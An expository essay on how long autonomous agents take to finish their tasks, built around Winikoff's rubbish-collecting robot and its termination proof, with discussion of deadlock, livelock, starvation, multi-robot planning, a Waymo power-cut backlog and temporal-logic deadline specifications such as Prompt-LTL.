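# Bounding how long an autonomous agent takes to finish its task

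## What it means for an agent to finish, and a robot proved to finish

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes autonomous systems as those that decide for themselves what to do and when to do it, and its examples include household robots, driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and satellites. Anyone who uses such an agent wants to know whether it will finish its task and how long it will take. Since Robert Floyd's work of 1967, computer scientists have had a general method for proving that a program finishes. Such a proof may not limit how long the program takes, so an agent that is certain to finish could need an hour or a century.

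In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, a discussion paper from the University of Otago, Winikoff (2010) used the example of a robot that clears rubbish from a floor and is simple enough to describe completely. He wrote out the robot's program, argued that it always completes its task, and then considered what such an argument is worth to people who have to rely on the robot.

### The robot

The floor is a square grid of cells. Each cell contains a whole number of units of rubbish, possibly zero, and some cells have bins. The robot has a fixed carrying capacity of at least one unit. It starts with the location of every bin and a partial map of the rubbish, which stores for each cell either an amount or a mark that means "unexplored". Its goal is a state in which it holds no rubbish and its map shows zero for every cell.

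It has four actions:

- **Move** takes the robot to any other cell. However far away the cell is, this counts as one action.
- **Pick** transfers rubbish from the current cell to the robot, as much as its capacity allows.
- **Drop** empties the robot's load, and works only at a bin.
- **Sense** records on the map how much rubbish the current cell contains.

Winikoff wrote the program in AgentSpeak(L), a language from which, according to Fisher and colleagues, most later agent programming languages descend. It has seven rules, which come to this in plain words:

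1. If the current cell is unexplored, sense.
2. If the robot holds nothing and the map shows zero everywhere, stop.
3. If the robot holds nothing, the current cell is clean and the map shows rubbish somewhere else, move to a cell with rubbish.
4. If the robot holds nothing, the current cell is clean and the map shows no rubbish but still has unexplored cells, move to one of those.
5. If the robot holds nothing and the current cell has rubbish, pick.
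6. If the robot holds rubbish and is not at a bin, move to a bin.
7. If the robot holds rubbish and is at a bin, drop.

After every action, the program goes back to the rules and applies one that fits. If several cells would do as a destination, it chooses one at random. The robot is also somewhat inefficient, because it heads for a bin after a single pick even if it has room for more.

### Instances, runs and costs

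A problem instance is one concrete case of a task. For the robot, it consists of a particular grid with particular bins and rubbish, a starting cell, a capacity and an initial load. A run is the sequence of actions the robot then performs. The cost of a run is what it consumes, which Winikoff defines as a natural number attached to a sequence of actions. It could count actions, seconds or money. When he measured his robot, he counted distance along the grid lines, so a trip between diagonal neighbours counts as two units.

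A small example (not one of his) shows why runs and instances need separate names. A grid of two cells by two has corners A, B, C and D, with A diagonally opposite D. The only bin is at A, and two units of rubbish lie at D. The robot starts at A with an empty load and can carry one unit at a time. If it happens to explore D first, it carries the two units to the bin one by one, then explores B and C, and has travelled 11 units when it stops. If it explores B first, then D, then C, it travels 9. If it explores both B and C before D, it travels 10. The floor and the program are the same each time, and only the random choices differ.

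The worst case for this instance is therefore 11. The worst case for a class of instances, such as all grids of that size with at most three units in a cell, is the largest value over every instance in the class and every run the program might produce. An average also depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each instance.

### Why the robot always finishes

Winikoff's argument uses a progress measure, meaning a number that falls as the agent works and cannot fall for ever. For the robot the measure is

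M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

where h is the amount of rubbish the robot holds and the sum runs over all cells ℓ of the grid. For an explored cell, w(ℓ) is the amount of rubbish that the map shows there. For an unexplored cell it is N + 1, where N is the most rubbish that any one cell contains at the start. Every unexplored cell therefore adds at least 1 to the total, and M equals zero only when the robot has explored every cell, the map shows no rubbish and the load is empty. That is exactly the goal.

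Each action lowers M. Sensing replaces N + 1 with the true amount, which is at most N, so M falls by at least 1. Picking up t units takes t off the sum and adds t/2 for the load, so M falls by t/2. Dropping the load removes its share, h/2. The load is weighted by one half because picking up rubbish would leave M unchanged if the load counted in full, and dropping it would leave M unchanged if the load didn't count at all.

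Moving is the difficult case because it does not change M. A robot that only moved would satisfy everything so far without cleaning anything. Winikoff rules this out by showing that no move directly follows another. After a move to a cell with known rubbish, the pick-up rule applies. After a move to an unexplored cell, the robot senses. After a move to a bin, it drops its load, or senses first if it has not yet explored the bin's cell.

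So at least one of every two actions lowers M by a half or more. M cannot go below zero, so it can fall only finitely many times, and the robot reaches its goal. The argument works for a grid of any size and any arrangement of rubbish, provided that there is a bin and the map never contradicts the floor. Winikoff's first version of the proof did not state these two conditions.

Here is the 11-unit run from the small case above, with N = 2:

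| Action | M afterwards | Distance so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start at A) | 12 | 0 |
| sense A | 9 | 0 |
| move to D | 9 | 2 |
| sense D | 8 | 2 |
| pick | 7.5 | 2 |
| move to A | 7.5 | 4 |
| drop | 7 | 4 |
| move to D | 7 | 6 |
| pick | 6.5 | 6 |
| move to A | 6.5 | 8 |
| drop | 6 | 8 |
| move to B | 6 | 9 |
| sense B | 3 | 9 |
| move to C | 3 | 11 |
| sense C | 0 | 11 |

The two right-hand columns, M and distance, never change in the same row, because M falls only while the robot stands still. The proof that the robot will finish uses M, which does not include distance, the quantity the robot's owner would pay for.

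### "Eventually", safety and liveness

The proof shows that the floor will *eventually* be clean. "Eventually" is a technical term in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. The formula ◊φ means that the condition φ holds at some future moment, with no limit on when.

Claims of this form are liveness properties, a term Lamport (1977) introduced in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* for properties which assert that something must happen. He contrasted them with safety properties, which assert that something will not happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport explains that Floyd had proved that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Lamport needed broader versions of both ideas because he was working on programs made of several processes running side by side, few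 of which had any reason to stop.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definition of a liveness property: every finite stretch of execution could still continue in a way that satisfies it. An observer can therefore never refute a liveness property by watching an execution. If the robot has performed a million actions and the floor is still dirty, it may still eventually finish, because the next action might be the last. When a safety property is violated, by contrast, the violation happens at an identifiable point. "The floor is clean within 1,000 actions" is a safety property, since a floor that is still dirty after 1,000 actions refutes it.

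Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property. In a deadlock, no part of a system can take another step because each part is waiting for another. People routinely check concurrent systems for deadlock, but it is hardly an issue for a single robot, which has no other robot to wait for. Termination is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider note that safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. A safety proof shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof needs a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever, such as M.

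In everyday use, people tend to assume a time limit that "eventually" doesn't state. Wayne, in *safety and liveness*, gives the example of a message to a friend about meeting for brunch. If the message arrives ten days later, it has arrived eventually, but nobody would say that the system worked. A proof of "eventually" is still useful because it shows that the program has no endless loop, but the owner of an agent working on a real floor needs more than that.

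### Winikoff's three claims

The first of Winikoff's three conclusions about specifications for agents is that specifying that an agent will "eventually" achieve its goal is too weak for a system in actual use, because its owners need to know that it will do so "reasonably soon". He argues that a printer spooler, the program that queues documents for a printer, will finish its jobs in good time if it has no deadlocks, but an agent such as a manufacturing scheduler or a robotic cleaner may take too long even without a deadlock.

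His own proof is good evidence for this, because it doesn't depend on which cell the robot picks as its next destination. Every line of the proof holds whether the robot always drives to the nearest cell the rules allow or always to the farthest.

The second claim is that what counts as "reasonably soon" depends on the problem instance. A fair time limit for a cleaning robot depends on how much rubbish there is and where it lies. A ten-minute limit would be generous for a nearly clean room but impossible to meet in a warehouse. Winikoff suggests comparing the robot with an ideal one, which requires working out how long the ideal robot would take on the same floor.

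Winikoff's third claim is that when performance is critical, people need strong guarantees about a system's performance and how much it varies, and that tests on sample cases cannot provide them. He accepts that engineers often deal with performance by means other than formal proof, and he does not say that every agent needs such guarantees. For a household cleaning robot, occasional slowness is a nuisance, and a few hundred test runs may well be enough to decide whether to buy it.

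His two examples of slow agents, the scheduler and the cleaner, are slow for different reasons, which he does not discuss. A manufacturing scheduler spends its time working out what to do, which is decision time. Twenty jobs on a single machine can run in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a program that searches among them for a good one may still be searching when the shift begins. The cleaner only has to check seven short rules, so it decides almost at once and then spends its time driving around, which is execution time. Many agents have both. Fisher and colleagues describe a common design in which an agent makes the high-level choices and a separate control system, such as an aircraft's autopilot, carries them out. Limiting how long the agent deliberates does not limit how long the flight takes, so a complete bound has to cover both.

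In addition to his proof, Winikoff measured the robot's execution time by running the program from every starting configuration in a narrow class on the 2×2 grid, with at most three units of rubbish in a cell. The basic robot travelled 6.18 units on average and 26 in the worst case.

The 26 follows from the rules. The robot can carry one unit and starts with a full load in the corner diagonally opposite the only bin, and each of the three cells without a bin contains three units. The first trip to the bin covers a distance of 2. Three return trips to the far corner add 12, and three to each of the two nearer cells add 6 per cell. Random choices don't change this total, and neither does choosing the nearest cell, because the distance comes from the robot's small capacity and the amount of rubbish. The average is less reliable because it gives every configuration in the class equal weight.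 It could be quite different on a real floor, where some corners collect more rubbish than others.

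## How an agent system without deadlock can still take too long

A system is free of deadlock if some part of it can always take another step until the work is done. But that step may achieve nothing, or the same part may take every step while another waits. Being free of deadlock also doesn't limit how many steps remain or how long each one lasts.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. If they can only drive forwards, they are in deadlock. If they can also reverse, the deadlock is gone, because each robot always has a move available. But they may both back away, both drive forwards again, and keep repeating this until their batteries run out.

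### When freedom from deadlock is enough

Some systems are guaranteed to finish their work as long as they never deadlock. *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning* (Okumura, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, a fleet of robots that travel on a network of places, each with room for one robot. Before they start, a planner gives every robot a fixed path to its goal. When a robot's turn comes, it moves to the next place on its path if that place is free, and otherwise stays put. Nobody knows the order or timing of the turns in advance.

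Robots can block each other permanently in two ways. Several may form a circle in which each needs the next one's place, or a robot may park at its goal while another still has to pass through. Okumura and colleagues count both as deadlocks, even if the rest of the fleet can still move. They prove that all robots arrive if and only if no order of turns can lead to such a deadlock. The proof assumes fairness, meaning that every robot keeps getting turns.

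The proof uses a progress measure, as Winikoff's did:

φ = Σ (|πᵢ| − cᵢ)

where |πᵢ| is the number of places on robot i's path and cᵢ is its current position along that path, counted from 1. So φ is the number of moves that the whole fleet still has to make. It never rises, because robots don't go backwards. Now suppose that every robot gets a turn and none of them moves, although some have not arrived. Each unfinished robot must then have another robot in front of it. That other robot is unfinished too, since a parked robot in the way would be a deadlock, so it also has an unfinished robot in front of it, and so on. The fleet is finite, so this chain must at some point come back to a robot already in it. That makes a circle, which is also a deadlock. At least one robot therefore moves in every round of turns.

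Before any robot starts, this gives a bound on the number of moves. If 35 robots have paths of 20 moves each, the fleet makes exactly 700 moves and needs at most 700 rounds. But fairness does not limit how long a round can last, so there is no bound in seconds, and the fleet could take a year. If the owner knew that every robot gets a turn at least once every two seconds, 700 rounds would take at most 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes.

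Okumura and colleagues also simulated 35 robots whose moves sometimes failed, leaving them in place for a timestep. Each robot had its own probability of failure, chosen at random between zero and an upper limit. The robots' total travel time averaged 941 timesteps with a limit of 0.2 and 1,730 with a limit of 0.8.

The robots' own pauses seem to explain nearly all the extra time, and waiting for each other very little. A robot whose moves fail with probability p needs 1/(1 − p) attempts per move on average. Averaged over the fleet, that is about 1.12 attempts with the lower limit and 2.01 with the higher one. Attempts and measured travel time both grew by a factor of 1.8. A rival method, which made robots pass each place in an order fixed beforehand, did worse. Its total grew by a factor of 2.5, from 1,015 to 2,551, because one late robot could hold up others that were ready to move.

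### Livelock

The proof for the fleet works because every move makes progress. In a livelock, a system keeps acting forever without getting closer to its goal.

Winikoff's robot can end up in an endless loop if its map is wrong. Suppose the map shows a unit of rubbish in a cell that is actually clean. The robot drives there, and because the map shows rubbish, the rule for picking up applies. The robot picks up nothing, so the map doesn't change and the rule applies again. Winikoff saw this loop when he ran the program. It also happens if the map overstates the amount of rubbish in a cell. If the map shows three units where there are two, the robot removes both and then keeps trying to pick up the third.

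The robot is never in deadlock, since it can always perform the next action. The proof fails at the step that assumes picking up always lowers the measure M.

Planning software can cause a livelock even when its information is correct. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner called RHCR (Rolling-Horizon Collision Resolution) for warehouses where robots get a new destination as soon as they reach their current one. To save computing time, RHCR only prevents collisions within a short window, such as the next 20 timesteps, and makes a new plan before any later collisions can happen.

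Li and colleagues give an example of this failure. Two robots stand face to face in a corridor, and each has to get past the other. RHCR uses a two-timestep window and replans every two timesteps. In the plan with the lowest total travel time, 10 timesteps, both robots wait for two timesteps and then drive straight through each other. RHCR allows this plan because the collision falls outside the window. Two timesteps later the robots have not moved, so RHCR produces the same plan again. They stay there forever, although one of them could take a longer route, for a total of 12 timesteps.

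Li and colleagues call this a deadlock, but by the definitions used here it is a livelock, because the robots have moves available and the planner keeps working. To fix it, RHCR counts how many robots a plan brings closer to their destinations. If the number is too low, RHCR lengthens the window and plans again. In the example, a window of three timesteps is enough to send one robot the long way round.

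### Starvation

In their experiments, Li and colleagues required each plan to bring at least one robot closer to its destination. A busy warehouse can meet that requirement even if one robot never reaches its destination. This is starvation, in which one participant waits indefinitely while others keep progressing.

Li and colleagues give the example of a crossing where many robots travel horizontally and one needs to cross vertically. Stopping the horizontal traffic would reduce how many destinations the fleet reaches per timestep, so a planner that maximises this number may keep the vertical robot waiting forever. A longer window doesn't help, and the problem can remain even if RHCR prevents every future collision. Li and colleagues accept this, choosing throughput over a guarantee that every robot reaches its destination.

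That may be a sensible choice for a warehouse owner, but it makes starvation hard to notice. In one of their simulations, 1,000 robots reached about 28 destinations per timestep. If one robot had stood still the whole time, that figure would have been only about 0.1% lower.

The usual way to prevent starvation is to give priority to whoever has waited longest. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) builds this into driving rules for autonomous cars. Every car counts the timesteps since it last made progress. When cars compete for the same space during a lane change, the one with the highest count goes first, and its count resets to zero once it moves forward. A car may only take actions that leave it and the cars around it able to brake safely.

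These rules do not prevent every deadlock. If cars fill a loop of streets around a city block, each waits for the car ahead and none can move. Cai and colleagues therefore require that N < M − 1, where N is the number of cars on the whole map and M is the number of spaces in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. They call this condition conservative, and it is very strict. If the smallest loop has 40 spaces, the entire city may have no more than 38 cars.

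Under this limit, and assuming such things as working traffic lights and error-free communication, they prove that every car will "always eventually" reach its destination. The theorem rules out deadlock, livelock and starvation, but it does not give an arrival time.

Cai and colleagues also ran simulations with more cars than the limit allows. They ran each of three maps 100 times, for 250 timesteps per run, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. By the end of a run, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a small city grid and 43% on a large one. New cars kept entering during the runs, so some of those still on the road had only just set off. The remaining cars were not necessarily stuck, but the results show that a passenger who knows there will be no deadlock still knows little about how long the journey will take.

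### Work that grows

An agent can also make progress with every step and still fall behind, because new work arrives while it is busy. Winikoff mentions people who drop litter while the robot is cleaning.

His robot as written would instead stop too early and report a clean floor with fresh litter on it, because it never rechecks a cell once its map shows zero there. An obvious improvement is to make the robot inspect cells again from time to time, but that would invalidate the proof that it finishes, because each new piece of litter the robot finds raises M.

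Suppose there are 60 units of rubbish on the floor and the improved robot clears 20 units an hour. If nobody drops more, it finishes in 3 hours. If people drop 15 units an hour, the amount on the floor falls by only 5 units an hour and the job takes 12 hours. At 19 units an hour it takes 60 hours, and at 20 it never ends. In general, with R units at the start, a clearing rate μ and a littering rate λ below μ, the time is R/(μ − λ). When λ is close to μ, a small change in the littering rate can greatly change the finishing time, even though the robot's speed stays the same.

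### Searching through too many options

The delays described so far have mostly been in execution time, but an agent can also take too long to decide. A search program is not in deadlock as long as it has another option to consider, and there may be far more options than it could ever examine.

Li and colleagues measured how long RHCR took to produce one plan for a simulated parcel-sorting centre. The table compares a version that prevents all future collisions with one that prevents only those in the next five timesteps. Both use the same underlying search method.

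| Robots | Preventing all collisions | Looking 5 timesteps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83 s | 0.61 s |
| 500 | 3.84 s | 1.12 s |
| 600 | 7.63 s | 1.87 s |
| 700 | 16.16 s | 3.01 s |
| 800 | over a minute in some runs | 4.73 s |
| 900 | over a minute in some runs | 7.30 s |
| 1,000 | over a minute in some runs | 10.97 s |

In the middle column, every additional 100 robots roughly doubles the planning time. Going from 400 to 700 robots makes the fleet 75% larger but increases the planning time almost ninefold. With the short window, a fleet of 700 robots reached only about 3% fewer destinations per timestep than with full planning.

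Whether these times are acceptable depends on how fast the robots move. RHCR gave the simulated fleet a new plan every five timesteps. If a timestep lasts one second and RHCR prepares the next plan while the robots follow the current one, it has five seconds to compute each plan. With the short window, it would finish in time for 800 robots but not for 900, which would have to stop and wait for the next plan. Throughput per timestep doesn't measure this delay because it excludes planning time.

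Preventing deadlock can require a long search. Okumura and colleagues prove that finding paths with their guarantee is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Even checking whether a given set of paths is free of deadlock is similarly hard. A fleet with a plan that guarantees arrival could still start late because the planner took so long to find it.

### Queues for a shared resource

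When several agents depend on the same resource, such as a charging station or a human helper, they may have to queue for it. Serving them in order of arrival prevents starvation, but the wait can still become very long if requests arrive faster than the resource can handle them.

Suppose a single operator answers questions from a fleet of cars and needs 30 seconds for each. With one question a minute, hardly any car waits. If four questions a minute come in for an hour, the operator answers 120 of the 240, and the last car in the queue waits another hour.

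Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The delayed answers sometimes added to the congestion. According to the company, the procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts.

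Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer, so some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

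Over the whole period, Waymo counted 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, which is consistent with long delays without deadlock. But Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the number of cars the backlog delayed is unknown.

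*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that a public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a Waymo car. The document does not establish whether either car was waiting for an answer from remote staff. Waymo has not given the city data on how long each stop lasted. Incident reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

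Emergency services also had to wait. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold. Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Each car was following a cautious rule that causes little delay on a normal day, because few cars need help at the same time. During the power cut, hundreds of cars sent the same request within a few hours. To reduce the number of requests, Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send requests less often.

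### What is different about a printer spooler

These cases make it possible to test Winikoff's claim that freedom from deadlock is enough for a printer spooler but not for an agent.

A system without deadlock can still keep a job waiting indefinitely. A print spooler that always prints the shortest document first may never print a 300-page report if people keep sending short letters, a problem called starvation. Printing jobs in order of arrival prevents this, but the queue can still grow all day if an office sends more pages than the printer can handle. Starvation and growing queues are familiar problems in ordinary software, as is priority inversion, where an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one.

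The second half of the contrast also needs qualifying. Okumura's robots are agents in a physical world, but freedom from deadlock guarantees that they arrive, because the planner has already made all their choices. Conversely, a program that looks for the best school timetable may run for weeks, though it is no more an agent than a spooler is. Winikoff describes the problem as only "somewhat" specific to agents.

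For both the well-behaved spooler and Okumura's robots, the amount of work is fixed before it starts. If 120 pages are ahead of a document and the printer prints 20 pages a minute, the document will start printing in six minutes. A 40-page document takes 40 pages of printing whatever the spooler does, and finished pages don't have to be printed again.

The amount of work a cleaning robot must do depends partly on which cells it happens to visit first, what lies in the cells it has not yet explored, and whether people drop more litter in the meantime. The robot's owner therefore has no obvious way to choose a reasonable time limit, whereas someone looking at a printer queue can estimate the wait from the number of pages.

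## Turning "reasonably soon" into a specification

A specification is an exact statement of what a system has to do. "The robot will clean the floor reasonably soon" isn't one, because two people could watch the same run and disagree about whether the robot had met it. Several exact conditions could replace it, ranging from "eventually", which sets no limit, to a comparison with the shortest possible run on the same floor. Some are easy to prove but give the owner little idea of how long the wait will be. Others are more useful to the owner but require information about the floor that may not be available.

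### "Eventually" in a finite system

In *From liveness to promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007) observe that designers tend to treat "eventually" as shorthand for "within some unknown time limit". This is often justified, because if a system has finitely many states and every run eventually reaches the goal, some fixed number of steps is enough for every run.

A state here means everything that can influence what happens next. For Winikoff's robot, that is its position, its load, its map and the actual rubbish on the floor. Suppose a system has n states in which it has not yet reached its goal, and some run needs more than n steps. This run is in a non-goal state at the start and after each of the first n steps. That makes n + 1 moments but only n possible states, so one state must occur twice. From that state, the system could repeat the same steps forever and never reach the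 goal, which contradicts the assumption that every run eventually reaches it. Every run therefore reaches the goal within n steps.

For the robot, this bound is far too large to be of any use. Take the 2×2 grid with a fixed arrangement of bins, a capacity of 4 and at most three units of rubbish in a cell. The robot has 4 possible positions and 5 possible loads. Each cell contains one of 4 amounts, and its map entry is one of 5 values, counting "unexplored". The number of states is at most

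4 × 5 × 4⁴ × 5⁴ = 3,200,000

and in all but about a thousand of them the robot is not finished. If an action takes ten seconds, the proof guarantees a clean floor in just over a year.

The longest run the robot can make in these conditions has 20 actions and would take a little over three minutes. It senses each of the four cells once and empties each with a single pick. It drops those four loads and the one it may have started with. It moves seven times, once to take its first load to the bin and six times to go to and from the other three cells.

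Leaving out the states in which the map contradicts the floor reduces the total to 81,920, which is still more than nine days of work. On a 10×10 grid, the full count exceeds 10¹³². The bound is so loose because the proof uses only the fact that the program always finishes. A program that went through nearly all its states before finishing would need about that long.

Some operating-system developers would see this as an extreme case of a familiar problem. They argue that a proof of correctness is worth little if the system is too slow for its purpose. One team, for example, designed an operating system that ignored all signals from devices while its core was running, because they doubted they could verify anything more responsive. On this view, engineers who simplify a system to make it provable must also show that it is still fast enough to use. They don't always have to prove a time limit,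 since a video player that works almost all the time is good enough. But a test should at least be able to show that the system fails the requirement, which no test can do if the requirement is only that the task finishes "eventually".

### A stated deadline

The obvious remedy is to write the limit into the formula. ◊≤k φ means that φ holds within k steps, whereas ◊φ sets no limit. The new formula is only an abbreviation for "φ holds now, or after one step, or after two, and so on up to k."

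Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to its operators, which can be in seconds or steps. *Bounded Response*, a template for writing requirements, has the form □(φ → ◊≤τ ψ), where □ means "at every moment". Whenever φ holds, ψ must follow within τ units of time. In the template's example, a machine that detects a malfunction has 11 time units to inform the user. An owner could use the same form to require a robot to finish within 600 seconds of every request to clean.

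A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a floor that is still dirty after k steps is enough to refute the claim. An engineer can then prove the claim by adding a step counter to the robot's state and showing that the robot never reaches a state in which the counter is at k and the floor is dirty. The owner can also check the deadline during a run.

If the limit is in seconds instead of steps, this depends on the assumption that time keeps advancing past any limit, as it does on real clocks. Imagine a robot whose first action takes one second, its second half a second, its third a quarter, and so on. It would perform infinitely many actions in two seconds, so a record of its actions, however long, would never reach the end of a ten-minute limit. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, points out that a response within a set time has many characteristics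 of a safety property, and he attributes this to time always advancing.

"Within five seconds" is also much easier to reason about than "exactly five seconds later". If time is continuous, no program can always decide whether any behaviour could satisfy a set of "exactly" requirements.

An average is a poor substitute for a deadline, because a system that stalls for five minutes in an hour can still have a good average if it is fast for the other 55. If short delays are harmless but long ones are not, a limit on total delay is more useful. For example, a video player may freeze for no more than ten seconds in any hour.

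A deadline is difficult to set because someone has to choose k. Kupferman and colleagues point out that the right value may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and may change whenever the system does. The right value also depends on the problem instance. Winikoff measured a worst case of 26 units for the 2×2 grid, so 26 would be a valid limit there, but the worst case rose to 56 when he added two cells to make a 3×2 grid.

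A limit that allows for the hardest floor is too generous for most others. In about 93% of the starting configurations on the 2×2 grid, the robot travelled 10 units or less. With a limit of 26, a robot could waste more than half its journey on nearly all of these floors and still meet the limit.

### A bound without a number

If nobody can name k in advance, the specification can require that some k exists. Kupferman and colleagues introduced Prompt-LTL for this purpose. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "eventually" and "always", with a prompt-eventually operator, written F_p. A system satisfies F_p φ if there is a single number k such that φ holds within k steps in every run.

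With plain "eventually", each run may have a different k, and k may grow without limit across runs. For a single run, the two operators mean the same thing, because any wait that ends has a finite length.

A system with two states, "dirty" and "clean", shows the difference. In the dirty state, the robot can either wait, which leaves the floor dirty, or clean, which takes it to the clean state. Without further assumptions, it might wait forever. Under fairness, it must eventually clean because that action stays possible, so every fair run reaches the clean state. But for any k, there is a fair run in which the robot waits k times first, so the number of steps has no bound. The earlier proof of a bound fails here because it constructs an endless run by repeating a loop, and fairness excludes that run.

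A finite system can also lack a bound without any fairness assumption, if the goal depends on more than a single state. Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state system that can be illustrated by a visitor standing in a clean room with a sweet wrapper. She may keep the wrapper, or she may drop it, in which case the robot removes it and the room stays clean from then on. In every run, the floor is eventually clean for good. But the visitor can hold the wrapper for any number of steps before dropping it, so no k covers every run.

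A program can check whether a system satisfies a Prompt-LTL formula without trying each value of k in turn. Kupferman and colleagues colour every moment of a run green or red, which divides the run into blocks of alternating colour. They then replace "within k steps" with "within two blocks", which ordinary LTL can express. If no block is longer than k steps, the wait is at most 2k steps.

To show that no bound exists, the program looks for a run that breaks the two-block rule and in which every block passes through some state twice. The stretch between the two visits is a loop, so repeating it enough times makes the block longer than any proposed k. If the program finds no such run, a bound exists. In theory, this check is in the same complexity class as the ordinary check for LTL.

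The bound may still be enormous. Kupferman and colleagues describe formulas that require a system to count from zero to 2ⁿ − 1, although the length of the formula grows only in proportion to n. With n = 40 and one step per second, the system would still qualify as prompt even though the count would take about 35,000 years.

Programs can also use a Prompt-LTL specification to build a controller, the part of a system that chooses its actions. Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann (2015) study this construction in *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time*. In the worst case, the smallest k that any controller can achieve grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the formula. Klein and Zimmermann (2016) find in *Prompt Delay* that the exponent gains one more level for controllers that may look at some of their future input before they act.

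A controller with more memory can sometimes respond much sooner. Tentrup and colleagues describe a family of specifications that a controller with a single memory state can meet only with an exponentially long wait, while a far larger controller meets them with no wait. Their algorithm finds a bound at most twice the smallest possible one. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2018) distinguishes asking whether some bound k on the wait exists from finding the best one. Only the second gives the owner a deadline. If she is told only that some k exists, she can't refute the claim by watching the robot, because k could be larger than any delay she has seen.

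In systems with several processes, the bound is often missing because the fairness assumption has no number, but that assumption can be given one too. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) calls a run b-bounded fair if no process goes more than b moments in a row without moving. Under this assumption, the robot with two states waits at most b times, so the floor is clean after at most b + 1 steps. The fleet of robots on fixed paths needed the same kind of assumption to turn its 700 rounds into a limit of 23 minutes.

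Jacobs and colleagues also prove that if pauses make no stretch of a run more than d times longer, a guaranteed response within k steps becomes one within d × k steps, and that no bound holds if the pauses can keep growing. For example, a robot that reports its position every ten steps is prompt, but it stops being prompt if it pauses for one step after the first report, two after the second, three after the third, and so on.

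They apply these results to systems with any number of identical processes, such as programs that share access to the same data. In many cases, checking a system with one particular number of processes is enough to show that a bound exists for every larger number. But their definition allows a different bound k for each number of processes, so adding processes may lengthen the wait.

### Within a factor of the best possible

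The conditions so far treat a nearly clean room and a filthy one alike, unless someone chooses a separate deadline for each. Winikoff's comparison with an ideal robot on the same floor avoids this, and a footnote in his paper defines it:

good(P, G, N) ⇔ ∀B ∈ A*: best(B, G) ⇒ N × cost(B) ≥ cost(P)

(He writes S₀ for B, but he also uses S₀ for the starting state.) The symbols mean the following:

- **P**, **G** and **N** are the agent's program, its goal, and the factor by which it may exceed the best possible cost.
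- **A\*** is the set of all finite sequences of actions, and **∀B ∈ A\*** means "for every such sequence B".
- **best(B, G)** means that B achieves the goal and that no other sequence achieves it at a lower cost.
- **cost(B)** and **cost(P)** are what the sequence B and the program consume from the same starting state.
- **⇒** means "if … then", and **⇔** means that the two sides are equivalent.

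With N = 2 and distance as the cost, the robot may travel at most twice as far as necessary.

The 2×2 grid is small enough to test this by hand. In the table, the only bin is in corner A, which is otherwise clean, and D is the diagonally opposite corner. The basic robot starts with a blank map.

| Starting situation | Robot's distance | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 1, full load, starts at D; three units each in B, C and D | 26 | 26 | 1 |
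| Capacity 1, no load, starts at A; two units in D | 9 to 11 | 8 | up to 1.38 |
| Capacity 4, no load, starts at D; one unit each in B, C and D | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity 4, no load, starts at B; one unit each in B, C and D | 7 | 3 | 2.33 |

The 26-unit run is the longest in Winikoff's measurements, but no robot with a capacity of 1 could do better on that floor. The 7-unit run is the most wasteful in the table, because the basic robot returns to the bin after every pick. An ideal robot would go from B to D to C, pick up a unit at each, and take all three to the bin in one journey of 3 units. An owner who set a limit of 10 units for every floor would reject the 26-unit run, which can't be improved, and accept the wasteful 7-unit run.

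So the factor measures how well the robot works and not how difficult its floor is, which is what Winikoff wanted. But the definition has two problems. First, it assumes that a program has only one possible run from each starting state, whereas the distance in the second row depends on the robot's random choices. Using the largest possible distance fixes this. Second, the formula doesn't require the program to achieve the goal. A robot that never moves passes for every N because its cost is zero, so the condition only makes sense together with a proof that the robot succeeds.

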